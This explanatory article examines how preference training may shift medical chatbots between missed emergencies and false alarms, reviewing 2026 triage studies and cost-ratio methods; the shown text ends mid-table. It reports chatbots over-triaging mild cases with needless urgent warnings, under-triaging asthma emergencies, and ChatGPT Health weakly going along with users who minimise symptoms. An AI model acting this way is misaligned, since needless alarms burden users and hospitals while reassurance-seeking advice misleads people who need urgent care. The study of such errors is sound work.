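# How preference training shapes the tradeoff between false alarms and missed emergencies

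## The two errors and how preference training works

Many people now ask an AI chatbot medical questions before they see a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how well chatbots advise people on seeking care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Developers usually put the models behind these chatbots through preference training, in which people, or models imitating them, compare answers to the same question, and training moves the chatbot's model toward the answers they choose. This could plausibly make a chatbot too quick to reassure people or too quick to send them to hospital.

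A chatbot could sensibly answer the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" by telling the user to sit down, sip some water, eat something if they have skipped a meal, and see whether the dizziness passes. It could also sensibly tell them to call an ambulance, because sudden dizziness can be a sign of stroke. The calm answer is right if the user then mentions a skipped meal and feels better within minutes, but not if they mention weakness down one side of the body, which requires the urgent answer. When Hua and colleagues sent this message to ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026, it gave both kinds of advice and left the questions that would have helped choose between them until the end. They thought it should have asked those questions first, with a brief safety precaution.

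### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A missed emergency is a case in which the model tells a user who needs urgent help to wait. Statisticians call this a false negative, and clinicians call it under-triage (triage is the sorting of patients by urgency). A false alarm, or false positive, is a case in which the model escalates, meaning it tells the user to seek urgent help now, when the user does not need it. Over-triage is broader and includes any advice to seek more care than the case needs. For example, a chatbot that sends someone with a mild cold to the family doctor over-triages but does not raise a false alarm.

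Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a model escalates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that it escalates. For a model that gives every case a score, both rates depend on the threshold for escalation. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the calculation, which is to choose a threshold, treat every case at or above it as positive, and count the right and wrong calls in each group. A lower threshold catches more emergencies and usually raises more false alarms.

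The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good model's curve bows toward the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking.

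Chatbots rarely give a score, so their advice across many cases gives only one point on the graph, not a curve. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each model, in separate queries, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. The probabilities give the curve, and the recommendations give the model's actual point on the graph.

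### When to escalate

Where the line should fall depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a message describes an emergency, and let the cost ratio R be the cost of one missed emergency divided by the cost of one false alarm. Count a false alarm as one unit of cost and a correct call as zero. Advice to wait then has an expected cost of p × R, since it does harm only if the emergency is real. Escalating has an expected cost of 1 − p. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

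p × R > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + R).

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold that minimises expected harm. If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is one half. The threshold falls to 1/6 (about 17%) at R = 5 and to 1/11 (about 9%) at R = 10. Someone who thought an unnecessary hospital visit was ten times worse than a missed emergency would wait for a probability of 10/11 (about 91%) before escalating.

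A model that follows this rule will often correctly escalate when its estimated probability of an emergency is low. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) illustrates the general point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. It also notes that the cost of an error can vary from case to case, as it does with the size of the payment. The harm from an error about symptoms varies too. A delay of some hours matters far more in a stroke than in a kidney infection, so using a single R for all messages is a simplification.

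Medicine has used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes as 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. When the decision is whether to escalate rather than whether to treat, B/H is R. Pauker and Kassirer also described a lower and an upper threshold, between which the doctor should order a test before deciding. A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a test is a follow-up question, which is what the dizzy user needed.

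The rule describes what a cost-minimiser should do, but Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from those doctors use. They argue that part of the gap comes from leaving out the decision-maker's values. Nobody can supply a correct R either. Yamin and colleagues point out that different values may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight.

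The rule also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Among all the messages to which a well-calibrated model assigns 10%, about one in ten is an emergency. A model can rank cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it ranks every case correctly but always reports half the true probability. Its ROC curve doesn't change, but with the threshold set at 1/6 it now escalates only when the true probability exceeds 1/3. That is the threshold for R = 2, so a hospital that asked for a ratio of five gets a ratio of two. Elkan described a simple type of statistical classifier that tends to order examples correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He advised finding the working threshold by trial on real data. Yamin and colleagues, who found most of their language models poorly calibrated, suggest the same for triage.

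### A thousand messages

Imagine that 1,000 people write to a chatbot about symptoms and 50 of them have an emergency. Under Policy A, the chatbot escalates sparingly. It catches 60% of the emergencies and has a false-alarm rate of 4%. Under Policy B, it catches 90% and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. The unit of harm is one false alarm.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
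| Missed emergencies | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 38 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Cost at R = 5 | 138 | 215 |
| Cost at R = 10 | 238 | 240 |
| Cost at R = 20 | 438 | 290 |

Policy A is better at R = 5 and Policy B is better at R = 20. They tie just above R = 10, because moving from A to B catches 15 more emergencies but adds 152 false alarms, or about ten for each extra emergency caught. The threshold formula gives the same answer. If B escalates every message that A does plus 167 more, then 15 of those 167 (9%, or roughly 1 in 11) are emergencies.

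Accuracy would be a poor guide here because it treats the two errors as equally bad. Policy A gives the right advice on 942 messages and Policy B on 805, but a chatbot that never escalated anything would beat both, with 950. Elkan observed that standard learning algorithms, which aim to maximize accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. When emergencies are rare, very few messages will reach that threshold.

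### What false alarms cost

A missed stroke can kill and a wasted trip to hospital usually does not, which is a reason to set R high. But if R is high enough, sending everyone to hospital minimizes the calculated harm, even though the harm from each false alarm does not stay fixed as false alarms become more common.

A false alarm frightens the user, takes up their evening and may leave them with a bill. It can also affect the other people in the waiting room. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, a systematic review, found that crowding delays assessment and treatment and lengthens hospital stays, although most of the studies it covers are observational and cannot fully separate the effects of crowding from those of a hospital's other problems. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM, 2026) estimated that 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025 were associated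 with long waits in emergency departments. Estimates like this rely on a ratio of deaths to long waits. For the Scottish figures in *Almost 900 excess deaths from long A&E waits in Scotland*, RCEM assumed one excess death for every 72 patients who wait a long time for admission.

The college mainly blames those deaths on "exit block", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Patients cannot leave the emergency department because the wards are full, with average bed occupancy at 93.1%. It would therefore be wrong to blame people who did not need to come. A person with harmless dizziness goes home without taking a ward bed, but does take up a nurse's time and a place in the queue for assessment, in departments with little to spare. RCEM's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England* counts almost 17 million attendances at major emergency departments in 2025, and around 90% of the clinical leads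 who answered a recent survey reported overcrowding at least several days a week. Extra demand from chatbots would probably do some harm in these departments, but these figures don't show how much.

The other harm is alarm fatigue, the tendency of people who hear too many needless alarms to stop responding to them. Hua and colleagues cite evidence from hospitals, where clinicians override a large share of the medication alerts on their screens, but this may not carry over to members of the public reading a chatbot's reply. Still, the share of needless warnings gives some reason to worry. Under Policy B the chatbot sends 235 urgent warnings, and 190 of them, or 81%, go to people with no emergency. If only 5 messages in 1,000 were emergencies, about 98% of the policy's warnings would be needless. If users came to ignore one urgent warning in three, only 30 of the 45 emergencies that Policy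 B catches would lead to urgent care. Policy A would achieve the same result with far fewer warnings if its users heeded them all.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web, and all later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook whose current edition dates from November 2026, describes the classic post-training recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The model first goes through instruction tuning, where it imitates good examples of questions with answers until it reliably answers what it is asked, and preference training then starts from the resulting model.

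The model writes two answers to the same message, such as a calm reply and an urgent reply to the dizzy user, and a rater picks the better one. The developer saves the message with the chosen and rejected answers, and collects many thousands of these records. In an early version of the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose among four answers, to make better use of the time they spent reading the prompt.

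Raters cannot read everything the model will write during training, so the developer trains a stand-in for them, the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a message and an answer into a single number, the score r. To fit the scores to the choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

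P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, and adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. For each recorded choice, training then reduces the loss

−log P(chosen answer preferred),

which is 0.13 if the reward model already puts the chosen answer two points ahead, 0.69 if it rates the two equally, and 1.31 if it has the chosen answer one point behind. Large losses cause large corrections. If raters are split over the dizziness answers and seven in ten prefer the calm one, the loss on that pair is lowest when the calm answer leads by about 0.85 points. The gap reflects how often raters chose each answer, and the formula has no place for R.

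In the next stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage. The reward model is only a proxy, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the language model close to text on which the scores are accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. The developer sets β, and a smaller β gives the scores more influence. In the exact solution, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability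 multiplied by e^(r/β). A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores can be read off from the model: up to a term that depends only on the message, r equals β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same message, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

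−log P(chosen answer preferred), with r = β × log(trained probability / starting probability).

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning version at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn dialogues. DPO rewards only the margin between the two answers, so, as Lambert notes, both can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data, which no rater has seen.

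The classic recipe has changed since 2022. Other models now do much of the comparing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI choices are less noisy but more systematically biased. An AI rater biased toward reassuring answers would therefore favor them consistently across the whole dataset. Preference training is also now one part of a longer post-training process, which includes large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in some recent models, a final stage that merges several specialist models into one. A chatbot that plays down chest pain may have learned to do so at any of these stages.

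### Recognition and the escalation threshold

Any kind of training could change a chatbot's record on emergencies by changing its recognition, which is how well it ranks emergencies above other cases, or its escalation threshold. Policies A and B may well come from one model with a single ROC curve and two thresholds. A model with better recognition might catch 90% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 4%. It would miss 5 emergencies and raise 38 false alarms per thousand messages, and it would do better than A or B at every value of R.

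Preference data could affect either a model's ability to recognise emergencies or its threshold for escalating them. If raters reward an answer for noticing that slurred speech changes the assessment, the model may become better at telling emergencies from other cases. If they prefer a soothing tone whatever the symptoms, the model may come to require more evidence before it escalates, even though its medical knowledge is intact. Yamin and colleagues stress that the two problems also need different remedies. A model that cannot recognise an emergency needs better diagnostic ability, while one with a badly placed threshold needs explicit instructions about priorities.

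Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a model's threshold has moved or its performance has worsened. Say a chatbot catches 90% of emergencies before a round of training and 60% after it. If its false-alarm rate has also dropped, from 20% to 4%, it may have moved from Policy B to Policy A along an unchanged curve, and a lower threshold could restore its sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate is still 20%, the model has either become worse at recognising emergencies or begun to apply its threshold inconsistently, and moving the threshold will not restore its earlier performance.

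## How often health chatbots miss emergencies or raise false alarms

Results from tests of health chatbots differ on which error is more common. In one widely reported test, a chatbot missed half of the emergencies. In another, 15 chatbots missed about one in twenty, and nearly all of their mistakes came from being too cautious. The researchers used different cases, products and scoring methods, which probably explains much of the gap.

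### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai in New York began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance, or a misleading remark about how serious the symptoms were.

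The answer to each prompt had to be one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes and only one level for the rest. The main results come from the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
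|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, each time recommending that the user see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also over-triaged 83 of the 128 responses about cases that patients could safely watch at home. Most of these advised seeing a doctor in the coming weeks, and none sent the user to hospital, so they were not false alarms. The 35 false alarms are all in the third row, where the only advice that would be too urgent is to go to the emergency department. This puts the false-alarm rate on these vignettes between 8% and 9%.

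When a chatbot's advice is too urgent for mild cases and not urgent enough for emergencies, it seems to be pulled toward the middle of the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this central-tendency bias and suggest that the extremes may be rare in training data. Shifting all the cut-offs between urgency levels in one direction would produce a different pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives each case an urgency score and uses three cut-offs to sort the scores into four levels. Lowering all three would make it over-triage more mild cases but catch more emergencies, and raising them would do the opposite. To make both errors, it would have to lower the bottom cut-off and raise the top one, or its scores would have to bunch together in the middle.

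Changing only the cut-off for sending patients to the emergency department would not have solved the problem either. According to the supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which break the errors down by specialty, ChatGPT Health sent a patient with Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face, to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses. It sent a patient whose asthma attack had continued after four doses of an inhaler there in only 4 of 32. The physicians had rated the asthma as the emergency and the palsy as a case for the next day or two. Caution about the palsy is understandable because facial weakness can also be a sign of stroke, but the chatbot still failed to recognize which patient needed care more urgently.

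### What the 52% rests on

All 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about two patients, each presented with and without test results. One patient had an asthma attack and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed it in 15 of 16 responses without test results and 13 of 16 with them. It missed ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses with test results and in none without them. Some of the asthma responses mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated this as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

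Later in January the team tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both figures depend on which conditions the team chose, so neither is an estimate of how often real users would get bad advice.

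In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees similarly thought that ChatGPT Health handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The referee also noted that changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances had little effect on the answers, so the team had not really run 960 separate tests. The team agreed and added to the paper that nobody yet knew whether the failure extended to other acute conditions. The safest reading of the 52% is that ChatGPT Health nearly always misjudged one asthma patient and sometimes misjudged one patient with diabetes.

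The misleading remarks made ChatGPT Health more likely to depart from its usual advice when two levels of urgency were acceptable. It did so in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Some of the remarks raised a false alarm, although the paper's abstract attributes the shift to friends and relatives who minimised the symptoms. Of all 40 shifts, with or without a remark, 21 were toward less urgent care. When only one answer was right, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. These results are weak evidence that ChatGPT Health goes along with users who want reassurance.

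The team also tested messages about suicidal thoughts, for which ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, a man had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared every time he described only his symptoms, but never when he added normal blood results. In both versions, the written advice was to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The banner is a platform feature shown below the model's answer, so its inconsistency is little evidence of how training shaped the model.

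### Letters and free text

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse reported. According to Digital Health Insights, the company designed the product for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. In the test, the chatbot could not ask any, because it was instructed to rely only on the message and choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

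A referee suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answers because they make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that free answers might hedge more. They had not tried other wordings of the prompt. They also argued that real users would probably fare no better, since a chatbot that misses emergencies in clean, complete descriptions is unlikely to catch them in incomplete ones.

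*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evaluation format affects triage results. An earlier version attributed triage failures to the format and "not model capability", and suggested that natural conversation fixes them. The current version withdraws that as a general claim because a second experiment suggested the opposite.

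For the first experiment, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages in a patient's style than on exam-style prompts. The largest effect came from an asthma case that the researchers ran 25 times in each format, with the same content. When asked to pick a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When answering in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

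The second experiment tested six models on the 60 original vignettes. It compared the original prompt with three alternatives that kept the medical facts the same. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format, with a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
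| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the models seemed to miss more emergencies when they answered in free text, partly because of how the researchers scored those answers. Given the symptoms of ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models judged the answers and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. They often scored this advice as C. When the same six models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

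On these four vignettes, every free-text answer that scored below D scored C. The scale has no level for same-day care, so "be seen within hours" gets the same score as "be seen the day after tomorrow", although only the second tells the patient to wait. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the user had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Because the test ends after one reply, answers get no credit for doing either.

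The scoring does not explain all of the models' apparent failures. When the asthma patient described only symptoms, the models recommended the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, 2 of 12 when answering with a letter alone and none of 12 in free text. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers doubted that this patient needed the emergency department. The same physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but this is limited evidence because it is one doctor's view of a small sample with many hard cases. Because the models produced a new answer for each format, some of the difference between formats may come from what they advised as well as how the judges scored it.

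The 17% is not directly comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test that product, which was unavailable in their region, and they ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On the same four prompts, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, did better on the full set, under-triaging 12.5% of the emergencies. All of OpenEvidence's misses were in the versions without test results.

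### Conversations with real users

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that conditional advice is a reasonable first reply in a conversation. Their argument holds only if the chatbot asks for the facts it needs and the user supplies them.

Hua and colleagues tested the chatbot's part in this with CARE-Bench, a set of 500 cases built from medical dialogues and consultations. Each case revealed the patient's information in up to three rounds. At each round, the right action was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care, which here includes same-day care. They tested 11 models on 269 held-out rounds. Each model answered once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then sorted the replies into the four actions.

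In 74 of the rounds, the patient had said too little for anyone to choose a level of care. Only 19.0% of replies to these rounds asked the needed question first, rising to 33.5% when the models were given the instruction. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away. Replies that mix questions with advice are hard to classify, and two human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on 95% and 85% of a sample. Even so, rates this low suggest that models often skip a question they need to ask. Asking can be treated as a third action, alongside escalating and waiting, with its own drawbacks.

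Eight of the 11 models recommended too much care (over-triaged) more often than too little (under-triaged) without the added instruction, and ten did with it. Some of this over-triage came from recommending a doctor when the right step was to ask a question. Gemini Pro under-triaged much more often than it over-triaged in both conditions. The table below shows how six of the models handled urgent care when they saw only the patient's words.

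| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

Models that missed fewer urgent cases escalated more of the non-urgent ones, and the remaining five models roughly fit the same pattern. Models that recognize emergencies about equally well but escalate at different thresholds would be expected to show this tradeoff, although HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, misses many urgent cases without avoiding many false alarms. The miss rates are rough because only 51 rounds called for urgent care, so each round changes a model's rate by about two percentage points. Hua and colleagues also capped replies at 300 tokens, or around 225 words, and estimate that this may have affected 9% of them.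 The cap could have cut off a wordy model's recommendation if it came last.

The models were better at judging a complete description than at noticing that one was incomplete. On the publicly released half of the test, their average accuracy with the added instruction was 58% over all rounds and 74% on the final round of each case, when they had all the facts. Vignettes that supply every fact in a single message therefore test the easier of the two skills.

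Real users often leave out facts. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). The researchers gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model, and the others used whatever they normally would.

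The language models gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when they worked from the scenario alone, but accuracy fell sharply when participants described the problem themselves. Some participants left out information or misread the reply. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term, or gave different answers for very similar symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite this trial as a reason to think their own test was, if anything, too easy. But lower accuracy can mean more missed emergencies, more unnecessary care or both, so the trial does not show which error chatbots make more often with real users.

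### Tests that find too much caution

The clearest evidence of over-triage comes from psychiatry. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 vignettes covering conditions such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each message contained all the relevant facts, and the chatbots chose among four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (with a wide confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%), and in every miss they recommended assessment within 24–48 hours. In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended more urgent care than the case required.

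Many of these errors were mild, such as recommending an appointment within a week for someone who needed only routine care. But the chatbots also raised false alarms by recommending immediate assessment for 47.6% of the patients who should have been seen within 24–48 hours. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help identify mistakes, because they reported high confidence in about 96% of their answers, including all 23 misses.

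The chatbots remained cautious without the multiple-choice format. In a second run, the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for one sentence about what to do next. The chatbots caught 96.2% of the emergencies, over-triaged 39.6% of all cases and under-triaged only 1.4%. Free text had made models look less safe on the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, but not here, possibly because the researchers asked the chatbots to say when the patient should be seen, which leaves less room for a conditional answer.

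Weilnhammer and colleagues offer two explanations for the caution and call both speculative. Stories of worsening mental illness may be common in the models' training text. Or developers may have made the models more careful during post-training, after news coverage of chatbots and mental health. If the second explanation is right, the results may apply more to suicide and psychosis than to chest pain. The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces rather than consumer products, where extra instructions and safety filters can change the advice. The messages were also unusually thorough, with a median length of 564 words. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

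Results for physical symptoms are more mixed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on 150 responses each to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses and over-triaged in 5.3%. The corresponding rates were 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. On the 50 high-risk responses, the under-triage rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. These are still far below ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate of 88% (28 of 32) on its one asthma patient.

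A larger test shows why the size of an error matters as well as its direction. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) covers 10,030 emergency cases and uses the five-level scale with which American hospitals sort patients, where level 1 means an immediate threat to life. Two versions of a triage tool under-triaged 67% and 85% of the 1,185 cases at that level. When the first version under-triaged, it almost always chose level 2, which is still high-risk. It put only 1.9% of these patients at level 3 or a less urgent level, compared with 45% for the second version. Under-triage is the only possible error at the top of any scale, so a high rate there may reflect small errors or serious ones.

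Hospital staff also use language models for triage, and a model's balance between under-triage and over-triage can change with the form of the notes it is given. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 353 records from a children's emergency department, using the nurses' ratings as the standard. MedGemma-4B-IT under-triaged 30% of patients and over-triaged 27% from the raw notes, but under-triaged 58% and over-triaged 10% from short summaries of them. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, over-triaged more often with both inputs, but the gap narrowed from 53% versus 6% on the raw notes to 31% versus 21% on the summaries. These models are not consumer chatbots, and nurses' ratings are often inconsistent.

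Developers also update their models often, so any of these figures may soon be out of date. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced that the ChatGPT Health study team would test updated versions. Newer models do not always catch more emergencies. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families, the newer model's sensitivity to psychiatric emergencies was 7.1 percentage points higher in Claude Sonnet, 4.2 higher in Grok, unchanged in GPT-5 and 3.6 lower in Gemini Pro. The newer Gemini Pro was still 25 points more accurate overall.

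## Whether models fail to recognise emergencies or set the bar too high

A chatbot's advice alone rarely shows whether it missed an emergency because it failed to recognise the urgency or because its threshold for escalating was high. Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to find out using the vignettes on which ChatGPT Health had missed half of the emergencies. They attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. They have good evidence that several current models can rank these cases by urgency and that the models' thresholds differ. Their evidence is weaker for ChatGPT Health itself, whose results suggest poor recognition as well as a high threshold.

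### Recovering a cost ratio from behaviour

The method needs only a model's written replies. Yamin and colleagues gave each model a vignette and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care. This question didn't mention a decision or its consequences. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same vignette and required a yes or no answer to whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Separating the conversations stops the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other.

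The next step is to find the threshold that best explains the decisions. Suppose a model mostly answers yes when its stated probability is above 20% and mostly answers no when it is below. The implied threshold t is 0.2, and turning the threshold formula around gives the implied cost ratio:

R = (1 − t) / t = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The model behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a false alarm.

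Real decisions rarely switch so cleanly, so the researchers fit a smooth curve. The approach comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, who borrowed it from economics, where it serves to infer people's preferences from their choices. Each error gets an unknown cost, and the model is more likely to take an action the lower its expected cost. With only two actions, the formula becomes

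P(escalate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(p × cost of a miss − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)).

The fit picks the two costs that make the model's answers most likely. Costs of 20 for a missed emergency and 5 for a false alarm give a threshold of 0.2, and imply that the model escalates 92% of cases at a stated probability of 0.3 and 8% at 0.1. Costs of 4 and 1 give the same threshold but imply 62% and 38%. Only the ratio of the costs therefore describes the model's priorities, because their overall size reflects how sharply it switches to escalating as the probability rises.

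This analysis compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, so it doesn't use the physicians' judgements. Only the ROC curve requires those judgements, because it shows how well the probabilities rank the cases.

### Good rankings and different defaults

Yamin and colleagues reduced the four levels of urgency in the original test to one question, whether the patient needs the emergency department now. For the main analysis, they dropped 384 variants in which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours, leaving 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. They tested two models from each of three developers: GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. They ran each model at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

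The main comparison covers four of these models at high reasoning, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. That rate is slightly higher than on vignettes with a single correct answer because this set adds 96 responses about milder cases with two acceptable levels of care, and ChatGPT Health recommended hospital in 15 of them. With no instructions about priorities, the other models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Since all the models ranked the cases well, Yamin and colleagues suggest that the systems perform differently mostly because their thresholds differ.

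The recovered cost ratios also varied considerably between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. All of them gave more weight to missed emergencies than to false alarms, some moderately and some strongly. A hospital that deployed one of these models without stating a priority would accept a cost ratio it had not chosen, and changing the reasoning setting could change that ratio.

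### Telling a model what each error costs

Yamin and colleagues then repeated the yes-or-no question with a cost ratio in the prompt. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. Three made a missed emergency 5, 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm, three made a false alarm worse by the same factors, and one treated the two errors as equally bad. For each ratio, they calculated the ratio that the model's decisions implied and compared it with the one in the prompt.

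| Models and reasoning settings | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every setting | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
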